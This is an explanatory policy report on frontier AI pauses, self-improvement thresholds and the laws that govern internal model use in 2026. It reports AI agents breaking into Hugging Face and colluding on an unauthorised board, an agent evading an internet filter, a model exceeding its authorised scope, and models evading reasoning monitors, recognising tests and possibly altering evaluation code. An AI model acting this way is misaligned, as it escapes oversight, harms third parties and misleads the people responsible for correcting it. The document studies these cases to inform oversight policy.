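Under the current text, Anthropic commits to delay in only two situations. The first is when it has, or will soon have, a model past the R&D threshold and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then delay until it can argue convincingly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has good safeguards. It will then delay until its own are at least as good.

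Neither commitment applies if even one competitor with such a model proceeds without good safeguards, which is also the most likely case. Amodei says US developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so Anthropic would find it hard to show that nobody else was about to catch up. It would also need detailed knowledge of its rivals' safeguards to satisfy the second condition.

Anthropic justified the change by arguing that the danger depends on what all developers do. If a careful company stops while careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace of development, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the best models. Anthropic conceded that this had not yet happened, but thought it likely enough to prepare for. The argument is strongest against a long pause, during which rivals could overtake the company that stopped. It gives much less reason to abandon a promise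 of short delays.

Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the change broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. In May 2025, Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported a smaller precedent, in which the company released its first model with a new level of safeguards without fully defining the next level, even though it had promised in 2023 to do so. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and that its current one did define capability thresholds for the next level.

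Other companies had already made their rules depend on what rivals did. Fortune (2025) reported that under its April 2025 framework, OpenAI would consider releasing a model with critical risk if another laboratory had already released a similar one. Previously, OpenAI promised not to release anything above medium risk. In its 2025 framework, Google also warned that its adherence might depend on whether others adopted similar protections.

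The new policy still lets Anthropic pause whenever it chooses. The company clarified this in April, after readers had found the February text unclear, and added that it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases the two commitments do not cover. So from February onwards, a long pause at Anthropic would depend mainly on the judgement of the company's leaders.

### The Hugging Face incident and the August pause

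OpenAI's first pause of the summer followed a containment failure. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Hugging Face detected the intrusion about a week before OpenAI announced that its systems were responsible.

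METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to work in isolation, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack, apparently mainly to find out how the evaluation scored them. All of this happened without a public release, during testing, when a company's internal rules are often the only ones that apply.

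OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6, its newest model at the time, High for cybersecurity. In Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026), Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network argued that if a model could do all this without counting as Critical, OpenAI needed to explain how its threshold worked. Fortune also reported a possible explanation, that Critical requires a more severe kind of vulnerability, such as one that gives an attacker deep control of an operating system. OpenAI kept the High rating for its earlier models.

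On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in its next model, Astra. Reuters reported that the company had paused internal work on Astra unless it met stricter controls. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, OpenAI said it was slowing down because of the Hugging Face incident and the early evidence about Astra. For two weeks it paused reinforcement learning aimed at deployment, and it kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold until 28 August.

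OpenAI rated Astra Critical on 1 September and began releasing it to selected organisations two days later, with restrictions on its hacking abilities. The first warning had come only 27 days earlier. The pause may have given the company time to build better safeguards, but if it delayed Astra's release at all, it was probably by weeks at most. The episode also shows that a rule to halt "until safeguards are adequate" may do little to delay a company that writes and judges the safeguards itself.

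### The September pause and GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's next pause was broader. On 20 September an agent in a training run got around a filter on its internet access and sent queries to an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India. OpenAI stopped that run. By 25 September it had also paused all other training, evaluation and inference "with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to OpenAI's agents probing US government websites over the summer.

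This pause probably came closer to interrupting a self-improvement loop than any other stop in 2026. Without tools, OpenAI's best models could still answer questions, but they could not edit code or run experiments on their own. The pause did not cover older models, so the company could have used them for some of the same work.

OpenAI set no end date for the pause and planned to resume once it was confident in additional safeguards. It released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November along with extensive test results, so some of the paused work had probably restarted within eight weeks. OpenAI later said the pause had "a real competitive cost" but gave no figure.

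On 28 September Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, to the public in October. In internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. KTVU reported that OpenAI researchers had raised the safety concerns, which suggests that staff can influence such a decision without formal power over it.

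A company that cancels a release loses the revenue from that model, but the cancellation affects self-improvement much less unless the company also restricts internal deployment. The gap in OpenAI's products was also short, as GPT-6.2 Astra went on sale 50 days after the report about GPT-6.1.

### Anthropic delays its next model

Amodei announced on 30 November that Anthropic had postponed pretraining from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* quotes his explanation that Anthropic wanted "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety". The postponement did not follow an incident. Anthropic will wait longer if it is not satisfied with its progress by January.

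Anthropic used the delay to move more staff to safety and security work. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company had already transferred dozens of technical staff, mostly from the teams responsible for pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference. It was now moving more than 100 others, including senior technical leaders. They were to improve monitoring, alignment and protection against the theft of model weights. Anthropic had also found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems and set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models.

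These transfers may slow the loop more than the new date does. A later start leaves the same team ready to begin in January and gives it extra weeks to plan. Moving senior people out of pretraining removes some of the human judgement that AI is still worst at replacing. But the effect lasts only while they stay in their new jobs, and some safety work, such as finding flaws in training environments, also makes models more capable.

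Much of Anthropic's other work continued. Mynavi News reports that smaller-scale internal research went on, and Claude could still write code and run experiments for it. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, but held back the general release of some newer models. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* quotes Amodei as calling the company's setbacks in launching models, both internally and commercially, "costly delays".

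How far a delay sets a company back depends on how quickly the field is moving. Amodei called six weeks "substantial" because the leading US companies are so close together and usually no more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as a year earlier, as METR estimated in the autumn, losing six weeks would set it back as far as losing 12 weeks would have then. The actual loss was smaller because only part of the work had stopped.

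Investors did not seem to penalize Anthropic for the delay. Its shares, listed on 19 November, rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical commentary, the index company MSCI was adding the shares to its global indexes at the close that day, which forced some funds to buy. The rise therefore doesn't show that investors welcomed the delay.

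An earlier delay at Anthropic lasted longer but attracted less attention. Tech Trenches cites an October post in which Amodei said the company had held back its Mythos model from February to June. He thought this had probably used up a significant part of its several-month lead. If he is right, Anthropic gave up more by withholding a finished model than by postponing the training of the next one.

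### When a threshold was crossed

These episodes tested the companies' willingness to stop, but not their rules on self-improvement. The clearest test of those rules came on 17 November, when OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. It was the first model that OpenAI both rated High for self-improvement and made available outside the company. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol, launched at the same time, stayed below that level.

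OpenAI's tests for the rating included finding out why past OpenAI experiments had failed, making a calculation run faster on one of its chips, shortening the training of a small language model, and improving a trained model by training it further on a fixed budget. Because someone else defined these tasks, they are a reasonable way to judge whether a model is as useful as a good engineer, which is roughly what High means, but they would be much less useful for judging whether it could run a research programme by itself.

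The High rating did not prevent the launch. OpenAI added monitoring and strengthened containment for internal training and evaluation. The company warned in the system card, which Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, that a model could alter evaluation code, produce unsuitable training data or mislead researchers about experiments. Such actions might look like ordinary work and affect later models.

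OpenAI also found that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitoring of its written reasoning in some tests, and showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. Both findings weaken the case for continuing with safeguards instead of stopping, because that case relies on monitoring and testing. Mowshowitz praised OpenAI for publishing the rating, but doubted that its safeguards would be enough when it mattered most.

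Anthropic has had trouble deciding what its AI R&D threshold should measure. It added the threshold in October 2024, split it in two in March 2025, replaced it in February 2026 and reworded it in April and July. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold then in force, which concerned the work of entry-level researchers. It acknowledged that a crossing was becoming hard to rule out and that its assessments were more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of its policy replaced that threshold with one for the work of large, top-tier teams.

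This looks like a company changing a threshold while approaching it. A more charitable reading is possible, because Anthropic had already promised to write sabotage risk reports for all future models that were clearly more capable, whether or not they crossed the old threshold. It published the one for Opus 4.6 that same day. Even so, the company could replace the rule just when it had become difficult to apply, with only its own board's approval.

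METR's autumn estimate shows that the new threshold is also difficult to apply. A doubling of the pace within a year resembles what Anthropic's policy describes, and METR's researchers believed much of the increase came from AI's own help. But they measured well-specified tasks, while the policy refers to overall capabilities and a different baseline. Anthropic would also have to predict whether progress would accelerate further. People could accept METR's numbers and still disagree about whether Anthropic had crossed its threshold. If Anthropic decided that it had, the policy would require a delay only in the two situations involving competitors.

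### Self-regulation and its critics

Amodei uses an argument he calls the "Race to the Top" to defend building frontier models at a cautious company. He argues that a company that adopts a good practice attracts staff who care about it, and its rivals copy the practice to compete for them. He writes that Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates, and that he asks those who joined because of such a practice to tell the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, those companies usually become interested in the practice.

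Some practices did spread this way. Other developers wrote safety frameworks after Anthropic published its own in 2023, and in September 2026 OpenAI matched Anthropic's promise to admit embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with nearly the same access as employees. But competition for staff doesn't ensure that companies copy only the stricter rules, because looser ones can spread for the same competitive reasons. In 2025 OpenAI changed its framework so that its requirements could change in response to rivals' releases, and in 2026 Anthropic made its pause pledge depend on competitors.

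Amodei also writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it could not build AI safely. In his reply, Mowshowitz objects that Amodei doesn't explain why he thinks it can be done safely, or why he would realise in time if he were wrong. This problem is more serious than bad faith, because even a sincere promise to stop offers little protection if the people making it rely on tests that a model may recognise and a threshold they find hard to define.

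Outside assessment could help, but companies have often kept the final judgement for themselves. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* notes that in the system card for the earlier GPT-5.5, self-improvement was the only tracked risk without an outside evaluator. It argues that independent bodies should decide when a model has crossed a threshold, because developers have a strong commercial interest in continuing. METR's later work at Anthropic partly answers this criticism, but Diario TI, citing TechCrunch, reports that Anthropic kept much of the evidence private for commercial reasons.

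OpenAI says in its defence that it has to make these decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards. It wants shared standards so that a cautious company does not fall behind, and it has proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. Amodei accepts that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore concede part of the critics' case but still ask the public to trust their judgement until other rules exist.

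Tech Trenches doubts that outsiders can verify even an announced pause. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date for pretraining or will see the day it starts. The company decides when the security work is good enough and what counts as safety research during its planned 14-day wait before using a new model to improve later ones.

Anthropic's share prospectus is the one piece of evidence that the delay was real. On 26 October, five weeks before Amodei's essay, the company told prospective investors that it had recently postponed pretraining a new frontier model by more than a month. It listed this among the risks to its business and warned that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and reduce revenue. Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic probably did postpone something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. That risk comes from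 securities law, which gives nobody outside the company a say in when the delay ends.

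## What the law reaches and what it leaves to the developer

At the end of 2026, none of the main AI laws in the United States or the European Union gave officials clear power to stop a company from using one unreleased model to build another. California regulates that use most directly, but it mainly requires companies to send the state a summary of their own risk assessments. Most other duties begin when a company offers a model to someone else, and a self-improvement loop can run for months before then.

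### Training, internal use and release

Legislators who regulate AI models have mostly chosen among three events to trigger legal duties: the start of a large training run, the developer's first use of the model in its own work, and release to customers or the public. The choice makes little difference for a chatbot that goes on sale as soon as it is ready, because these events fall close together. They can be far apart in a self-improvement loop. If a developer holds back a finished model for four months, as Anthropic did with Mythos, it can use the model during that time to work on a successor.

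*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) argues that rules tied to public release miss the risks of automated AI R&D, citing companies' internal use of Mythos and GPT-6 Astra before release.

A rule triggered by training applies earliest, but the model does not exist yet, so officials have to judge it by its planned compute or its predecessor. If the rule is triggered by internal use, they can test the finished model before it has built anything. If it is triggered by release, they may know much more about the model, but the model may already have helped to train the next one.

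In October 2023 President Biden ordered companies to report training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations (single steps of arithmetic), but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. In June 2026 Trump signed a new order on government review of models before public release. An earlier draft gave the government 90 days for the review, but Trump cut this to 30 after industry objected, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026). Participation is voluntary, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*.

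To see what each set of rules covers, suppose a company in California earns $50 billion a year from older models that it sells worldwide. It trains a new model, A, with 3 × 10²⁶ operations and keeps it for its own staff. A then does most of the work of designing and training a successor, B, which takes twice as much compute to train. The company releases neither model.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act of 2024 imposes demanding duties on developers of advanced models, but Article 2 excludes research, testing and development work on a model before a company places it on the market or puts it into service. It also excludes models that exist solely for scientific research. The Californian company has commercial aims, so it probably could not use the scientific exclusion, but it is unlikely to need it as long as A and B stay in-house.

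The duties become heavy once a model is on sale in Europe. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a thirtieth of what A used. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass this threshold. It must also test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. But the Act defines a provider as someone who places a model on the market, so the company is a provider of its older models but not of A or B.

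The Act's preamble exempts a model that a company uses only for internal processes, provided those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. If A also maintained the software behind the company's European services, the Commission could argue that A was essential to them. The argument would be weaker for A's work on B, because B has no customers. The Act does not define "essential", and its preamble guides interpretation but creates no duties.

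The Act's Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, deals with self-improvement more directly. Companies sign it voluntarily, as one way to show that they meet the Act's duties. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed, xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Signatories must always assess the risk of losing control of a model. The code lists self-improvement among the possible causes, along with models that create or improve other AI systems autonomously. It also lists the ability to automate AI R&D among the capabilities a developer should consider.

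Signatories have to assess these risks throughout a model's life, including before release. If the company planned to sell B in Europe, it would have to consider during development whether people could lose control of B. It would make that judgement itself, and would not have to give the Commission a full report until around the time of release.

Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, test models, require safeguards and have a model withdrawn from sale. It can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide revenue, or €15 million if that is more. For the company in the example, 3% is $1.5 billion. These powers are a serious threat to a company selling a model, but withdrawal from sale has no effect on a model that only its developer uses.

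### California

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers internal use. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and imposes its heaviest duties on those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The company exceeds both thresholds, whether or not it releases A.

Under California's SB 53, a covered developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the developer manages catastrophic risks from using its models internally, including the risk that a model evades oversight, and how it reviews its safeguards before using a model extensively inside the company. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it sets, the developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of those internal risks. The public can't obtain these summaries through records requests. SB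 53 also requires a public report on each new model, but only when the developer makes the model available to others.

The company has considerable control over what the summary contains. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping to make weapons of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control. Faster AI research is not on that list. The company could conclude that A had doubled the pace of its research without posing a catastrophic risk, and the state might never learn about it.

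In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz doubts that risk reports bind companies that don't respect their spirit. He points out that Anthropic wrote a compliance framework for SB 53 separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. He takes this as a sign that a company will, if it needs to, prepare one document for the law and another "for real".

SB 53 requires developers to report certain incidents to the state within 15 days. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. A model's deception of its developer to get around monitoring counts if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. OpenAI's agents injured nobody when they attacked Hugging Face in July, so the law probably required a report only if they had deceived OpenAI in this way.

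Only the state's attorney general can bring a case under SB 53, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which the company in the example earns in about ten minutes. The whistleblower protection may matter more, because it covers employees responsible for dealing with the most serious risks, who are among the few people likely to notice if a summary left something out.

### New York and Illinois

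New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December under an agreement to replace much of it with text close to California's, and the new text dropped the ban. Developers will have 72 hours to report a serious incident, compared with 15 days in California. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them, and repeat violations can cost up to $3 million.

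The RAISE Act's duties on internal use largely follow SB 53, but the Act covers only models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York. If only staff in California used A, on servers in California, the company could argue that the Act did not apply.

In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei groups Illinois's SB 315 with the California and New York laws as "transparency legislation", meaning that developers must disclose their safety procedures and tests and report critical incidents. Anthropic supported all three. Amodei describes the power to block a model as a further step that governments had yet to take. If that description is right, SB 315 could require the company in the example to disclose more but would not let Illinois stop it.

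### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Unlike most of the laws, it covers training as well as deployment. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of oversight. Companies monitor their models' capabilities and alignment and stop the models from hacking other systems. An internal team checks that this monitoring works, an outside auditor checks it independently, and a board committee receives the results and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

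If the Californian company had signed the accord, it would be expected to monitor B during training. The accord does not settle whether A's internal work counts as deployment. The auditor would assess whether the company's controls worked as intended, not whether A should be training B at all. The accord does not specify a common auditor or a standard testing method, and the company would not have to file anything with the government.

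Signing is voluntary, and Trump called the accord only "morally binding". According to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), the accord states that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations." *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called the accord "a start" and that David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were already accepting responsibility for safety.

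### Who could stop the company

The table shows what the company would have to do about A and B while it kept both models to itself.

| Rules | What it files | Who sees it | Who can order a halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Probably nothing | Nobody | Nobody before release; the Commission can then restrict or withdraw the model |
| SB 53 | Summaries of internal risk assessments, usually every three months; some incidents within 15 days | California's Office of Emergency Services | Nobody; the attorney general can seek fines |
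| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Similar summaries, if the law covers the model; incidents within 72 hours | New York's Department of Financial Services | Nobody; the state can seek fines |
| June 2026 executive order | Nothing without a planned release | Nobody | Nobody |
| White House Accord | Nothing to the government | Outside auditor and a board committee | Only the company |

A California official would probably be the first to hear about A's work, up to three months after it began. If B took ten weeks to train, it could be ready by then. Even an official alarmed by the summary could only ask questions, warn others or look for a violation punishable by a fine.

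A court could in principle order developers to stop. Actualno's *Страх от загуба на контрол*, a Bulgarian news report, links to coverage of a lawsuit to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX from developing AI. US courts generally require plaintiffs to show a concrete injury that has happened or is about to happen, which is difficult when the danger comes from a model they have never seen. People harmed by a model could sue for damages, but only after the harm had occurred.

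If the company later decided to sell B, most of the duties would apply to B. California would require a public report and Europe a risk assessment, and the company could offer the US government an early look. Regulators would be examining B with little information about A, the unreleased system that designed it.

### A power to block training and internal use

Amodei's own proposals moved towards closing this gap during 2026. In June he proposed that qualified outsiders test large models for risks in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated R&D, and that the government be able to block a model's deployment if the tests found an unacceptable risk. In the example, such a law might have required tests of A's research abilities but would not clearly have let anyone stop the company from using those abilities.

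In November he extended the power to training and internal use. Diario TI reports that companies would have to assess alignment, monitoring and security whenever they began training a new frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies or licensed third parties would test models, and every frontier company would host embedded evaluators in a system similar to bank supervision. Regulators could also block a model that passed a set level of capability without matching improvements in safety. A qualified agency, such as the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), would set those levels.

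The Californian company would then have to submit to scrutiny at least twice before B existed, once when it put A to work and again when it began to train B. A regulator could refuse at either point. Even if the regulator didn't refuse, Amodei's waiting period would delay A's work on B.

However, a power to block a model is weaker than a requirement to approve it first. An agency's delay stops a product only if the product needs approval, as modified crops do in Europe. In June Amodei compared his plan with the rules for aircraft, under which a manufacturer can't sell a new airliner for passenger service until a regulator has certified it. A bill would have to specify whether models are allowed or forbidden by default, because his principles do not fully settle this.

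Mowshowitz supports the risk assessments, tests and audits but wants Amodei to explain what would make them effective. He notes that the major companies already test their models, and that a test changes little unless a bad result has consequences. A power to block internal use could provide those consequences, but only if the law also defined a bad result. Amodei's phrase "unacceptable risks" leaves that definition to the regulator.

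Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that judging models case by case will fail because nobody, including regulators, can yet reliably determine a model's future dangers, according to Common Dreams (2026). They fear that companies would "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval". The same report quotes Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety nonprofit, who thinks the proposals would let the industry get too close to full RSI and would not prevent progress from accelerating dramatically.

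### The bill to ban superintelligence

On 23 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had working rules and procedures for reviewing models. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports that developers would then need the department's approval before deploying advanced systems. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence. Individual violators could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face a "corporate death penalty".

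Casar told reporters that the bill targets recursive self-improvement (Common Dreams, *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*). In the sponsors' announcement, he said it would immediately halt "the capacity for AI to develop new AI instead of humans" (Orlando Advocate, *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*). Under the bill, the Californian company would almost certainly have to stop. It could not start training B during the pause, and A's ability to do the work might itself be illegal, even if the company promised not to use it.

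Much of the ban's scope would depend on how officials read "instead of humans". Token human involvement might be enough to escape the ban, but if it applied whenever AI did most of the work, it might cover what Anthropic and OpenAI were already doing in 2026. Bodkin and colleagues cite a survey of 25 AI researchers in which 14 ranked automated AI R&D as a serious or primary risk. Some participants doubted that anyone could define an effective red line for it, and one of them warned that the more concrete a red line is, the less it has to do with the risk of an intelligence explosion.

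The definition of superintelligence raises a similar difficulty. The September announcement describes AI that exceeds human cognitive performance "across most domains" or that could destroy or disempower humanity. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary by Sanders and Casar, is broader and covers systems that match human performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, as well as systems that someone could easily modify to do so. Models already on sale in late 2026 might meet that broader definition. The difference matters because the new department would supervise the destruction of any system that counted as superintelligence.

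Supporters can reply that a broad ban is safer than a narrow one when nobody can measure the danger precisely. If a broad ban is mistaken, the harm falls mostly on companies, which lose models that would have been harmless. Under Amodei's approach, a regulator who wrongly allows a model exposes everyone to it. How much weight to give each error depends on how likely one thinks catastrophe is, which is why people who agree about what AI can do still disagree about the bill.

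### Federal and state law

A federal law could also leave officials knowing less than they do now if it preempted state laws, overriding them with something weaker. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, though an executive order cannot itself repeal them.

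In the example, the summary that the company sends to California is the only filing certain to give an official any information about A's internal use. If Congress preempted SB 53 and replaced it with a law that applied to models only once they were released, the company would not have to tell any official about that use.

There are reasons to want a single national law. A state that tried to halt self-improvement might only move the work to another state, and the federal government has more expertise in national security than California's emergency office. Companies also prefer one set of rules. But so far, the rules in California and New York are similar enough that a developer could satisfy both by meeting the stricter deadline for reporting incidents.

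Amodei wrote in November that any federal bill should be "primarily" a floor, with states free to go further in most areas (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). He also opposed weakening liability, so that a company that obeyed the law could still be responsible for harm it caused by carelessness. Mowshowitz agrees on both points. He would let Congress override the states on ordinary matters such as labelling AI-generated content, but would have it preempt state rules for frontier models only as narrowly as possible.

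A few weeks earlier, Anthropic had lobbied in the opposite direction. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research institute, says that the company had supported only one federal bill, an industry draft from October. According to Common Dreams, that draft would have overridden some state AI laws and let the government block a dangerous model only if it posed imminent catastrophic harm. That standard is poorly suited to self-improvement, because one model might do nothing dangerous itself but make the next more capable, and that model might do the same for its successor. An official might be unable to show that a catastrophe was imminent until it was too late to prevent it.

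Bullock says he would love to be wrong, but he expects Anthropic to keep opposing strong laws whatever its chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes. Amodei says getting his principles into law will be one of his top priorities. Bullock suggests testing this by writing the bill that Amodei's essay describes and asking Anthropic to support it publicly.

### Regulatory capture

Sacks calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry's dominant companies shape its rules to suit themselves. According to *AI leaders beg* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026), he argues that testing and auditing are fixed costs, which large companies can absorb but small ones can't. He is especially worried for businesses that build many small custom models.

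Suppose compliance costs $50 million a year. That is 0.1% of revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion, but half of revenue for a start-up that takes in $100 million. The simplest solution is to exempt the start-up. Amodei would regulate only companies at or near the frontier, and SB 53 imposes its heaviest duties only on those with more than $500 million in revenue. A business that adapts a small model for its own customers would be well below both limits.

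Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video start-up Argil, thinks a narrow rule can still protect the leading companies. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports his argument that companies with "armies of lawyers" would write the rules and then shut others out. This is a better objection than Sacks's, because the costs would fall on a challenger just as it became a serious competitor. But an audit would add only a small fraction to the cost of training a frontier model. A slow or biased approval process would be a greater obstacle than the fees.

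Exempting smaller companies creates risks of its own. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates have long worried about small models that people can download and strip of their safeguards. The exemption is less of a problem for RSI than for threats such as cyberattacks, because a self-improvement loop needs much more compute than most small companies have.

Westover and Sheffield also warn of regulatory capture, but they fear rules that are too easy on large companies, while Sacks fears rules that are too hard on small ones. Both could happen at once, because an expensive test that every large company passed would burden smaller competitors without restraining the leaders. That is a reason to judge a bill by whether it could ever stop the companies that support it.

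### Officials and the administration

Le Pogam also objects that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but not at all about aligning the officials who would hold the "kill switch". An official who can halt a company's research can also use that power to punish a critic, favour a competitor or extract concessions unrelated to safety. Amodei himself could be a target. Basu calls him "a MAGA bogeyman", and Amodei's own plan could give the president's appointees the power to stop his company's work.

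To address this, Amodei proposed in June to limit the power to the four risks on his list and to add protections against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions, but he did not say what those protections would be. US courts can already overturn arbitrary agency decisions, and licensed private testers could make it harder for an official to invent a danger. Neither protection is complete. A court might take months to reverse a wrongful halt, and Amodei considers even six weeks a substantial delay.

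President Trump's opposition to slowing AI down was the objection to a federal law that mattered most in practice during 2026. In September he told the UN General Assembly that the United States would "encourage it, not rein it in", Common Dreams reported. He considers AI a race that the country has to win. Amodei replies that restrictions on China's access to advanced chips can protect the American lead while developers slow down enough to work safely. His argument depends on the restrictions working and on a president willing to give up some of that lead for safety.

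VandeHei and Allen observed that 11 weeks after Amodei's first essay there were still no new laws. Some members of Congress wanted to act faster than the president, and in September a bipartisan group of ten House members asked their leaders to speed up pending AI oversight bills. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, Actualno reports, which gives such bills a better chance of a vote. Until Trump's term ends in January 2029, however, any bill he vetoes will need a two-thirds vote in both houses to become law.

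## Access to chips, electricity and money

A self-improvement loop needs chips, electricity and money, and others can withhold all three even if no law forbids the loop. When governments and local residents withheld these resources in 2026, they were mostly worried about China, electricity bills or water, and seldom about self-improvement.

### What a loop uses

The final training run, which produces the finished model, takes only a small share of a developer's research compute. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, with 9.6% going to final runs for models it released. The rest paid for experiments of various sizes, synthetic data, basic research and unreleased models. The share for final runs was 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, two much smaller Chinese developers.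 Final runs probably account for a somewhat larger share of the actual calculations than of the spending, because experiments leave chips idle more often.

Research agents also need compute for inference. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) reports that the share of research compute going to the company's own coding agents grew 100-fold in six months. OpenAI did not publish the share, so it could have risen from 0.1% to 10% or from 0.01% to 1%. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) found no public figures for what any developer spends on inference for research. They suspect this spending is still low compared with spending on staff and experiments.

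### Who supplies it

An AI company's managers first decide how to divide its chips between research and customers, since a chip can't serve both at once. OpenAI split its compute about evenly between R&D and customers in 2025, after giving research a larger share the year before, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). For 2026 it committed to spending about $50 billion on compute, roughly triple its 2025 budget. An even split would put about $25 billion into R&D. OpenAI could double that without buying more chips by moving all its compute to research, but it would lose the customer revenue that helps pay for the chips.

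Cunningham and colleagues note that outside investment pays for most of what the leading developers spend, so investors can slow recursive self-improvement by declining to fund the next expansion. They have little reason to do so while they expect it to be profitable.

OpenAI and Anthropic also rent nearly all of the hardware they use from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle, some of which build competing models. Anthropic rents some of its hardware from SpaceX, which develops frontier models under the name SpaceXAI. A supplier that refused to renew a contract could set Anthropic back faster than any state regulator could, but it would lose a large customer.

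Despite depending on so many suppliers, the leading developers had obtained a great deal of compute by the end of 2025. Epoch AI expresses its estimates as the equivalent number of H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip:

| Developer | Median estimate, December 2025 | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
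| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

OpenAI's computing fleet drew about 1.9 gigawatts, up from 0.2 gigawatts two years earlier, and its computing power had grown about 17-fold. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI still used only 10–15% of the world's AI compute then. Companies were spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year to add more, and the world total was doubling about every seven months. If construction stopped, OpenAI could still expand for a while by outbidding other users for existing compute.

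### Chip exports to China

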